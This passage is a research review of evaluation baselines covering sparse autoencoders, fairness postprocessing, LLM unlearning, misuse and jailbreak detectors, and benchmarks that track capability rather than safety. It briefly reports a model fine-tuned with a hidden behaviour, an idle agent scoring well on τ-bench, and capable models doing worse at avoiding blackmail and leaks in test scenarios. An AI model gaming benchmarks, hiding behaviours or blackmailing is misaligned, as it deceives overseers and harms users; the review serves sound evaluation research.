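*From Input to Output* (2026) kept AxBench's concepts and tried to predict which SAE features would steer well. On one layer of Gemma 2 2B, its filter improved on the unfiltered SAE score of 0.140 by 23.2%, which would put the filtered score at about 0.17. Wu and colleagues reported 0.178 for difference-in-means and 0.731 for prompting on the same layer. Part of the filter's gain came from excluding some concepts, so better feature selection alone does not seem to close the gap.

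Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting is an unfair comparison because developers train these models to follow instructions. That objection matters if the aim is to learn whether SAE features correspond to something real in the model, but not if the aim is only to control the output. They themselves describe steering with features as a kind of controlled damage that is less useful in production.

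### Do SAE features improve probes?

An SAE might be more useful as a source of inputs for an ordinary classifier. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page. The SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose activity differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations, with ten hyperparameter settings each.

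To avoid picking the best SAE probe on the test data, Kantamneni and colleagues selected the method with the best validation score for each task. They then measured whether adding SAE probes to the available methods raised the test AUROC. With plenty of balanced data from Gemma 2 9B, they selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC.

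Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes on poor training data, where SAEs had a better chance of helping because a probe with a few meaningful inputs has less noise to fit. They cut the training set to as few as two examples and varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Adding SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any training set size or class balance. They also flipped up to half of the training labels. Because this makes validation scores unreliable, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average.

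SAE probes also often generalized worse to new kinds of input. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the text into French, the AUROC dropped to 0.64 because the feature did not activate on the French phrase.

These results conflicted with an earlier report from Anthropic, in which SAE probes slightly beat ordinary ones. Anthropic's SAE probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had read only the last token. When they did the same as Anthropic on 60 of the tasks, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baseline was still reading only the last token. Once they added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent wins had come from a weak baseline.

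SAEs helped the team notice faults in data. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, one feature with an AUROC of 0.82 responded mostly to punctuation, which led them to find that the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Logistic regression would also have led them to this fault, since it was most active on punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text. In a grammar dataset, both methods exposed sentences with wrong labels, but a single SAE feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on those sentences. This is a real advantage for SAEs, but the evidence for it comes from one dataset.

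Kantamneni and colleagues call their study a single data point, not a wholesale critique of SAEs. A better SAE probe might still beat the baselines, but they argue that researchers who try to build one should put equal effort into improving the baselines.

### SAEs with random parts

If SAEs often lose to simple methods on practical tasks, the case for them depends more on scores that seem to show they have found meaningful features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested those scores with three random controls:

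- a frozen decoder, in which every feature has a random direction that never changes
- a frozen encoder, in which random weights largely determine what activates each feature
- a soft-frozen decoder, in which directions can change during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on three main tests. The interpretability score measures how accurately a language model can use a feature's description to predict which texts activate it. Sparse probing measures how well the best single feature identifies a concept such as a profession. Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

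The controls scored 0.87 for interpretability, 0.69 for sparse probing and 0.73 for causal editing, compared with 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. The match was less close than these figures suggest, because no single control got all the high scores. The table shows results for one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

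| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Across all models and layers, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. They were better in all 30 on explained variance. Training therefore helps, but often surprisingly little on sparse probing and causal editing.

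The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its features have practically no chance of aligning closely with a given true direction. But a feature with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction it has learned. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen feature's similarity to a concept can be almost 30 times what chance would produce. Its causal editing score is therefore weak evidence that random directions are good enough. The frozen decoder's sparse probing score is stronger evidence. With 73,728 features to choose from, one is likely to track the concept fairly well even if its direction is meaningless.

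Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations, where the true directions were known. Each activation combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Some directions appeared much more often than others, as concepts do in real text. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% in an easier version where every direction was equally common. TopK had no such advantage on real activations, where its random controls again came close to the trained version.

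This test is direct evidence that an SAE can reconstruct activations well and still miss most of what produced them. The random controls concern how SAEs are evaluated. If an SAE with meaningless directions scores nearly as well as a trained one, a high score doesn't establish that the trained SAE's features are meaningful. The features may still be meaningful, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of the evaluations, not a verdict on SAEs.

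### Whether the scores can rank SAEs

Researchers also use these scores to decide which new SAE design is better. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits SAEBench, the standard collection of tests, and recommends abandoning two of them because they did so badly.

One of the two tests, spurious correlation removal, starts with a biased classifier, such as one trained on data in which all the doctors are men. It removes the SAE features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Chanin ran it on artificial data with known features and included a perfect SAE built from those features. At the default setting, which removes ten features, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the test removed 500 features, its scores had a rank correlation of −0.64 with how well the SAEs had recovered the true features. For the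 other test, targeted probe perturbation, the correlation was −0.03 at the default setting. On a real model, both scores fell during training when the tests removed 500 features, as if training made an SAE worse.

Sparse probing did better, with correlations from 0.48 to 0.87 for concepts within the SAE's reach, but it is noisy. Chanin estimates that a difference between two single runs of the one-feature version is reliable only if it is at least 0.035. The frozen decoder and the fully trained SAE, on the same layer of the same model, differed by 0.029. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the noise, but a researcher who ran the test once could easily have ranked the two in the wrong order.

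The most reliable test uses the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues collected to compare SAEs with ordinary probes. Even this test did not distinguish well between SAEs of similar design. When Chanin trained four variants from three random seeds each, only seven of 34 measures distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those seven measured only reconstruction. On several of the other measures, a different variant scored best for each seed.

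Good scores don't guarantee that another SAE would find the same features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on much less data than usual. On Gemma 2 2B, SAEs trained on 5 million tokens stayed close to a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens in reconstruction and sparse probing, but only 2% of their features closely matched one in the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

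A figure much higher than 29% may not be realistic. Chanin cites earlier work in which SAEs trained on the same data from different seeds shared only about 30% of their features. Ghosh and colleagues cite evidence that the unstable features fall within the same small regions of the activation space each time, so different SAEs may be dividing up the same information in different ways. That is reassuring about the SAE as a whole, but it doesn't support treating one particular feature as the model's concept of deception.

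### Looking for concepts nobody has named

Prompting, difference-in-means and probes all require someone to specify a concept first. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that this explains most of the conflict over SAEs. The negative results come from tasks where the concept is an input, such as detecting mentions of dogs or making a model less sycophantic, while the positive ones come from tasks where the concept is the output. For example, researchers have used SAEs to find which concepts predict engagement with news headlines and which ones a model represents while adding numbers. A linear probe can't answer such questions because researchers would already need to know which concept to train it to detect.

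This is a good reason not to treat AxBench as a test of everything SAEs can do. But discovery can have simple baselines too. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of finding unexpected differences between models. Both start with the models' replies to the same 1,000 user prompts. One method passes the replies through a separate model with an SAE and looks for features active more often on one model's replies than on the other's. The other method asks a language model to list the differences between each pair of replies, then groups and summarises those differences.

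The methods with and without an SAE predicted differences in new replies about equally well, and each found differences that the other missed. In one test, fine-tuning on risky financial advice shortened a model's average reply from 496 tokens to 68, and only the method without an SAE detected the change. In a comparison of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the SAE method described an increase in mathematical notation more explicitly. It tended to report details such as "pipe (|) and hyphen (-) characters" where the other method reported tables.

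Neither method found the hidden behaviour in another model, fine-tuned to assume the user was female. The assumption almost never appeared in the replies, so no method that reads only text could have found it. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it. An SAE trained on the model's own activations would be one way to look, without anyone having to suspect gender beforehand.

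## Fairness, unlearning and misuse detection against cheap alternatives

Prompting is simpler than using sparse autoencoders, and it beat them at steering because its answers contained the intended concept. A simple method can also score well without achieving the goal, as the idle agent did on τ-bench. The difference between achieving the goal and only scoring well matters in fairness, unlearning and misuse detection, where most comparisons left out an obvious simple method.

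### Fairness: one model, several thresholds

Suppose a lender's model scores each loan applicant and approves everyone above a threshold. In group A, it approves 80% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would default. In group B, it approves 60% and 10%, so it rejects applicants who would repay twice as often as in group A. Error-rate parity, also called equalized odds, requires both approval rates to be the same in every group. The size of a violation is the largest gap between groups in either rate, here 0.20.

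The simplest remedy is postprocessing, which keeps the finished model and sets a separate threshold for each group. Lowering group B's threshold might raise its approval rates to 70% for applicants who would repay and 22% for those who would not, which would cut the violation to 0.10. If half of group B's applicants would repay, the share of correct decisions in that group would fall from 75% to 74%. Hardt and two colleagues proposed this method in 2016, and hundreds of later papers claimed to improve on it by altering the training data or building the fairness requirement into training.

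In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested those claims with more than 11,000 models on 11 tasks from 6 datasets. Most of the data came from a US census survey, with tasks such as predicting a person's income or health insurance, and the groups compared were racial. For each task, Cruz and Hardt trained 20 combinations of ordinary models and fairness methods, with 50 random hyperparameter settings each.

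Cruz and Hardt identified two faults in earlier comparisons. Researchers usually required postprocessing to achieve exact parity but allowed other methods a small violation, which makes higher accuracy possible for those methods. The methods also started from different underlying models, much as metric learning papers used different backbones. Cruz and Hardt fixed the first fault with a version of postprocessing that allows any chosen level of violation.

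They fixed the second problem with a step they call unprocessing. It keeps a fair model's scores, drops the fairness requirement, and picks the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy. Suppose a fair model is right 78% of the time and an ordinary one 80%. If unprocessing raises the fair model to 79%, its scores are worse than the ordinary model's. If it raises it to 82%, the fairness method has produced better scores, and anyone can postprocess those scores too.

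For each task, Cruz and Hardt took the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy on validation data and postprocessed it to many levels of violation. On the test data, this model matched or beat every other model at every level, within 95% confidence intervals. The comparison is demanding because, with 1,000 other models on each task, some would have scored well on the test data by luck.

The fairness methods can still be useful despite this result. On three of the five census datasets, one of them produced the most accurate model before postprocessing. This may be partly because some use far more computing, about ten times as much in one case. In theory, postprocessing should also do well when a model's scores are close to the best possible. Such scores are plausible for census tables, but Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text.

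Postprocessing therefore reaches the goal if the goal is error-rate parity and the decision-maker may use group membership. The law often forbids using it. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991, for example, bars employers from using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes on employment tests, as postprocessing would. Even where the method is legal, a lender has to know each applicant's group to apply it. Some rival methods need that information only during training, so they can still be used when postprocessing can't, but the study doesn't show which of them is best in that case. Exact parity can also require some random decisions, so that two applicants with the same score and group get different answers. Allowing a small departure from parity can avoid this.

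Cruz and Hardt cite critics who object to parity itself. Some would use error rates only to diagnose a problem, while others reject equalizing them altogether.

### Unlearning: a filter that removes nothing

Unlearning aims to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, such as private details, a copyrighted book or facts useful for building weapons, without damaging the rest. Ideally, the model would end up as if it had never been trained on the material. Retraining from scratch without that material would achieve this but is too expensive for a large model, so most methods fine-tune the existing one. Benchmarks test the model with questions about the material to be forgotten (the forget set) and about other things (the retain set).

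*Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) compared fine-tuning with guardrails that leave the model's weights unchanged, namely an instruction in the prompt and filters that check the question or the answer. WMDP is a multiple-choice benchmark of expert knowledge that could help someone make weapons or launch cyberattacks. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly. Lower is better in the first three columns, where guessing would give 25%, and higher is better in the last.

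| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 58.1 |
| RMU (fine-tuning) | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 57.1 |
| SSD (weakens selected weights) | 50.2 | 35.0 | 33.8 | 40.7 |
| Prompt | 48.7 | 39.8 | 39.0 | 46.1 |
| Input filter | 47.5 | 37.4 | 35.3 | 56.6 |

The filter suppressed about as much as SSD and did far less damage, but RMU was much more effective on biology and cybersecurity. The paper's summary, "comparable to finetuning", therefore slightly overstates this result. On Llama 2 7B, a small model, the prompt halved the model's familiarity with the Harry Potter books, while fine-tuning reduced it further within 20 steps. The prompt also cut accuracy on a commonsense test from 58% to 19%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Larger models followed the instruction better.

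A simple filter most clearly matched unlearning methods on TOFU, a benchmark with 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. The filter searched the questions and answers for the forgotten authors' names. It blocked at least 99.7% of the forget set, and the model still answered every retain question correctly.

The filter removes nothing from the weights, so a test it passes does not measure removal. Thaker and colleagues assume a user who can reach the model only through a company's service and asks ordinary questions, and for that user, hiding an answer may be as good as deleting it. If the company releases the weights, or a court orders it to delete the data, the filter is not enough, even though it passes the test. The name search may not work even for the ordinary user, because nearly every TOFU item names its author, while real questions about a person often won't include the name.

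TOFU also has a stricter test, which checks whether a model's answer probabilities differ detectably from those of a model retrained without the forgotten authors. A p-value near zero means the model fails. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, report that a plain output filter failed on Llama 2 7B with a p-value of 0.0002. Their own method, which also leaves the weights unchanged, scored 0.16, the best in the comparison. GUARD recognises a question about forgotten material, looks up the original answer, and blocks its key phrases as the model writes. It therefore has to keep a copy of what it is supposed to have forgotten, and the stricter test does not catch this.

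### When the questions change

In *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker and colleagues made small changes to the benchmarks. They first surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used separate forget and retain questions. They then joined one TOFU question of each kind into a single query. A model retrained without the forgotten author made up an answer to the forget question and answered the retain question correctly, as it should. ECO, a method that uses a classifier to recognise forbidden questions, gave both correct answers in one example, including the one it was meant to suppress. More often, it refused both questions, including the one it should have answered.

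One test on WMDP replaced a wrong option in ordinary retain questions with "SARS-CoV-2". This should not make a question harder, and the original model's accuracy generally rose. After unlearning with RMU, accuracy fell by about 28 points, almost to the level of guessing. The unlearned model seems to have reacted to a term associated with the forbidden topic, even though the term had no bearing on the answer.

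ECO scored high on WMDP because its classifier had learned a surface cue. The testing software put a line naming the topic before each question, and the word "college" appeared in that line only for retain questions. The classifier sorted the questions perfectly with this line, but its accuracy fell to 37%, worse than random guessing, when the line was removed.

### Testing the tests

Since 2025, researchers have worked harder to check the metrics themselves. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) trained 30 models on TOFU's forget set and 30 without it, then measured how well 12 metrics told the two groups apart. Word overlap with the right answer had an AUROC of 0.79, while the truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers, reached 0.95.

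Dorna and colleagues also compared eight unlearning methods and gave each 27 tuning trials, which is fairer than most comparisons in this field. But all eight methods change the weights. They excluded prompts and filters because these become impractical as deletion requests pile up. When Thaker and colleagues used Llama 2 7B as a filter, accuracy on the retain set fell from 75% with two forgotten authors to 21% with twenty. That is a good reason not to deploy a filter, but a weak reason to leave one out of a comparison, where it is used to show what the metrics miss.

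Another common check is relearning, in which evaluators train the unlearned model a little more to see whether the knowledge returns. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite a case in which a model's WMDP biology score rose from 29.9% back to 62.4%, almost the 64.4% it had before unlearning. But they also show that this test can teach the model something new. They trained Phi-1.5, a model older than TOFU, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors rose significantly, although its original training data could not have included them. The questions evidently share cues, so a recovered score doesn't prove that the model had retained the knowledge. Evaluators can control for this by giving the same training to a model that was never trained on the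 forgotten material, as the relearning test in *OpenUnlearning* does.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, look inside the model instead. They copy one layer's activations from the unlearned model into the original and measure how much the log-probability of the right answer drops. They do the same with a model retrained without the forget set, which shows how large the drop should be. For each layer:

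erasure = drop with the unlearned model's activations / drop with the retrained model's activations

The score is the average of this ratio over the layers, with each ratio limited to between 0 and 1 and each layer weighted by the drop the retrained model causes there. Suppose the retrained model causes drops of 2 and 1 at two layers, and the unlearned model causes drops of 0.5 and 1. The ratios are 0.25 and 1, and the score is (2 × 0.25 + 1 × 1) / 3, or 0.5. Unlike the output tests, this score distinguishes an unlearned model from an unchanged model behind a filter, which would score 0 because copying its activations into itself changes nothing.

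On TOFU, the score separated models with the knowledge from those without it with an AUROC of 0.971, the best of 20 metrics. But it needs a retrained model for comparison, and a company with a large model cannot afford to train one.

Internal scores can also mislead once models are trained to optimize them. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) examined 398 unlearned models and found that one such score predicted how much knowledge would return after further training. When the researchers made a low score part of the unlearning objective, the score fell but more of the knowledge came back. Most evaluations do not use internal scores. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, concludes that current evaluations mainly measure whether a model has stopped showing the knowledge.

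### Misuse detection: asking a general model

Many companies put a separate detector in front of a chatbot to catch harmful requests. A simple baseline is to ask a general-purpose model whether the request is harmful. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) compared the two for CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. Their benchmark, BELLS, has 990 plain requests, split equally between harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 disguised versions. They tested five specialised products and six general models, and gave the general models a short instruction to answer 0 for benign or 1 for harmful.

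The BELLS score is a weighted average of the share of plain harmful requests caught (25%), the share of disguised harmful requests caught (25%) and the share of plain harmless requests let through (50%). A detector that flags everything or nothing therefore scores 0.5. The two detection columns in the published table seem to be swapped, judging by the separate results for each type of harm, so the version here switches their headings.

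| System | Plain requests caught | Disguised requests caught | False alarms | BELLS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| Mistral Large | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

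All six general models scored higher than all five products, although Mistral Large and NeMo were practically tied. NeMo also relies on a general model, since it sends the request to GPT-3.5 with an elaborate prompt. GPT-4 helped label the requests, which may have given it a small advantage.

The lowest scores are weaker evidence of poor detection than they seem, because they belong to LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, which are meant to detect jailbreaks, not plain harmful questions. LLM Guard caught more disguised requests than Mistral Large did, but the false-alarm rate covers only plain requests. According to the team's blog post, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, most of the products flagged anything in a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. Such a detector can score well on detection by recognising the template, regardless of whether the request inside it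 is harmful.

A commenter on the post objected that having a model monitor itself roughly doubles the compute needed for every query, and that the harmless test requests were too mild to show how often a prompted model flags requests it shouldn't. The team replied that a smaller model could monitor a larger one with perhaps 10% more compute, but had not tested this.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems and also measured their speed and cost. General models no longer had an advantage on plain harmful requests. Qwen3Guard, a specialised model, caught 94.9% with no false alarms in 0.19 seconds. The best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5% in 0.72 seconds, and the difference in detection was not significant. At the reported prices, checking a million chatbot replies would cost $950 with GPT-5.2 and $86 with Qwen3Guard. Processing replies in batches would cut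 Qwen3Guard's cost to about $11.

A small Mistral model initially had the highest score, 97%, but the test data was confounded because a related Mistral model had written some of the harmful requests. After another model paraphrased those requests, the small Mistral model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

Results differed for jailbreaks because this test included disguised harmless requests. Lakera Guard caught the most attacks, 95.3%, but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests. Its balanced accuracy was 0.57, not far above the 0.5 it would get by flagging everything. The general model, GPT-5.2, did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.87. It caught 90.5% of the attacks and flagged 15.9% of the harmless requests, but it costs more and takes longer to respond.

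Specialised detectors did best on prompt injection. PIGuard caught 92.1% of injections with 0.3% false alarms, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. But Waibl and colleagues asked the general models whether the text was harmful, not whether it contained an injected instruction, and they acknowledge that a more suitable prompt might narrow the gap.

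## Safety scores that rise with general capability

General capability helped GPT-4 beat specialised misuse detectors, and it can also raise the scores used to rank chatbots by safety. The baseline for such a score is to use a more capable model without doing any safety work.

Suppose a company's new chatbot scores 65% on a truthfulness test, up from 50% for the previous version, and the company credits a new training method. If other chatbots of similar ability average 64% without that method, the method can account for only one of the 15 points. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined which safety benchmarks have scores that rise with general capability in this way. The title is the paper's term for presenting capability gains as safety gains.

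### Measuring capability with one number

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then found the table's first principal component, which is the set of test weights, with squares that add up to 1, that gives the models' weighted totals the largest variance. A model's weighted total is its capability score.

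With two positively correlated tests, both weights are about 0.71. A model that is 1.2 standard deviations above average on one test and 0.8 above on the other has a capability score of 0.71 × 1.2 + 0.71 × 0.8, or 1.42.

A single capability score can summarise 12 tests only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. The average correlation between two tests was 0.68, and the first principal component captured 71% of the variance. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, while a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

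The last step was to calculate the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark, with every benchmark oriented so that higher means safer. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models. It is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

### Which safety scores follow capability

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
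|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that a judge model rates highly | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resisting an automated jailbreak | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text games | −0.50 |
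| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.82 between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. They conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks are closely correlated with capability. For the 21 models whose training compute they could estimate, compute had a correlation of 0.92 with QuALITY and 0.83 with TruthfulQA.

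In ethics, benchmark scores for knowing moral norms correlated with general capability, unlike scores for behaving well. Ren and colleagues offer this distinction tentatively because they found that plausible arguments poorly predicted the correlations. AdvGLUE, for example, tests robustness by adding typos and misleading wording to ordinary language tasks. Its correlation with capability was 0.66, compared with 0.62 for the same kinds of task without the changes, so the changes did not separate robustness from general ability.

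Two parts of the same benchmark can also correlate differently with general capability. BBQ tests for social bias with ambiguous questions, where the text doesn't settle the answer, and clear ones, where it does. The correlation was −0.37 for the ambiguous questions and 0.77 for the clear ones. BBQ includes the clear questions as a comparison, but Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind used them as a safety metric for its Gemma models.

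The estimate of "around half" depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. The list includes GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, because researchers use it to study how people can supervise models that know more than they do. GPQA scores had a 0.78 correlation with general capability, which is unsurprising for a science exam that other researchers use to measure capability. This correlation is a reason not to treat a model's own GPQA score as a safety result, but a supervision experiment could still use the questions well, for instance by comparing how accurately people judge a model's answers with and without help.

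### Calibration and the Brier score

The choice of metric can decide whether a safety score follows capability. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it gives 70% as its confidence. A common metric is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. For confidence in a single answer, it splits into two terms:

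Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Accuracy here is the share of correct answers among those given with the same confidence. The first term measures calibration, and its square root is the root mean square (RMS) calibration error. The second term shrinks as a model gets closer to always being right, however well calibrated it is.

Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% as its confidence. Its calibration is perfect, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Another model is right 95% of the time and always gives 85%. Its calibration error is 0.10, but its Brier score is 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.06. Lower Brier scores are better, so the worse-calibrated model ranks first.

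Ren and colleagues found that the chat models' accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge exam, had a correlation of 0.96 with calibration when calibration was measured by the Brier score, and 0.20 when it was measured by RMS error. The Brier score is still suitable for comparing calibration techniques on a single model if the techniques don't change its accuracy.

### Agent benchmarks that disagree

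Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on the agent safety benchmarks R-Judge, AgentHarm and InjecAgent, the last of which tests resistance to prompt injection. The benchmarks ranked the models in substantially different orders. If they all mainly measured general capability, the rankings would be roughly the same. The table shows where four of the models ranked, with R-Judge ranks based on the share of harmless records that each model cleared.

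| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18th | 17th | 1st |
| o3-mini | 1st | joint 6th | 4th |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 6th | 1st | 13th |
| Mistral Large | 14th | 9th | joint 17th |

Llama 3.1 8B may have come first on AgentHarm partly because it is weak. An agent that attempts a harmful task and fails also gets credit. But weakness does not guarantee a high rank, since Mistral Nemo did slightly worse than Llama on GPQA and came 15th on AgentHarm.

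These rankings differ, but the benchmarks can all still be valid because they test different behaviours. A developer choosing a model therefore can't substitute one score for another.

Across all 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no rank correlation (+0.02) between the R-Judge and AgentHarm scores in the table. They initially thought there was a trade-off because the correlation among the first seven models was −0.64, which seemed to show that models that avoided harmful tasks were also too suspicious of harmless records. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, which is about what chance would produce with unrelated scores. The 18-model result is also unstable, because leaving out one developer's models could move it anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39.

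The correlation with capability was also unreliable in small groups. The correlation between MMLU and the share of harmless records a model cleared was 0.85 among the first nine models but fell to 0.16 with 20. R-Judge's F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU across 20 models, and this stayed between 0.72 and 0.82 whichever developer's models Wang and colleagues left out. The two metrics differ because only F1 depends on how many unsafe records a model catches.

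An earlier check also found no agreement between agent benchmarks. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on four benchmarks, including AgentHarm and InjecAgent. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when every model has the same average rank. W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), below the average of 0.25 expected from four unrelated rankings, so there was no sign of even weak agreement. With only 12 models, however, the check could easily have missed a weak relationship. The median correlation between benchmarks in the later audit was 0.22.

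### Adjusting for capability

A safety score may predict how a model behaves elsewhere only because both depend on capability. Partial correlation tests for this by removing the part of each variable that capability predicts, then correlating what remains. Suppose five models have these ranks, where 5 is the highest:

| Capability | Safety score | Task success | Safety remainder | Task remainder |
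|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | +0.6 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | −1.2 | +1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | +1.2 | +1.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | −0.6 | −1.0 |

The safety score and task success have a rank correlation of 0.4. The best straight line for predicting safety rank from capability rank rises by 0.8 per rank. It predicts a safety rank of 1.4 for the least capable model, whose actual rank is 2, so the remainder is +0.6. The best line for predicting task success rank from capability rank rises by 0.5 per rank. The remainders from the two lines have a correlation of exactly zero, so capability accounts for all of the original 0.4 correlation.

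Wang and colleagues applied this method to τ²-bench, the customer-service test, using MMLU and GPQA together as the measure of capability. Capability correlated with success on the retail tasks at 0.60. After they adjusted for capability, none of the three safety scores was significantly associated with task success, and the strongest association had a magnitude of 0.23.

With about 20 models, this is weak evidence that no association exists. If the true partial correlation were zero, the measured one would still vary by about 0.25 from sample to sample. Wang and colleagues estimate that their test has an 80% chance of detecting a true association of about 0.62. By the same kind of calculation, detecting an association of 0.3 would take about 86 models. Models from the same developer also tend to resemble each other, so they provide less independent evidence. When the researchers allowed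 for this, the interval for AgentHarm ran from −0.79 to +0.23, so a strong negative association with task success remains possible.

One association survived the adjustment, a partial correlation of 0.72 (interval 0.17 to 0.97) between AgentHarm scores and resistance to a separate set of jailbreaks. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so they probably capture something that knowledge exams miss. The correlation doesn't show that either test measures safety in general. More capable models tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44).

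### When a correlated score is still useful

A benchmark that follows capability may still measure something important. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents. A hospital choosing a chatbot should prefer one that makes fewer false statements, even if the improvement came entirely from a larger training run. The objection is to crediting a safety method with that improvement. Safety researchers may also achieve more by working on problems that greater capability alone will not solve.

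The most direct way to test a safety method is to compare the same model with and without it. A benchmark that correlates strongly with capability across models can still work for this comparison, provided researchers also check that the method did not simply make the model more capable. Ren and colleagues doubt that people will keep making this check once a benchmark becomes popular. They point to research on image classifiers, where early robustness metrics controlled for general accuracy but later work gradually stopped using them. They prefer metrics designed to remove the effect of capability, such as RMS calibration error.

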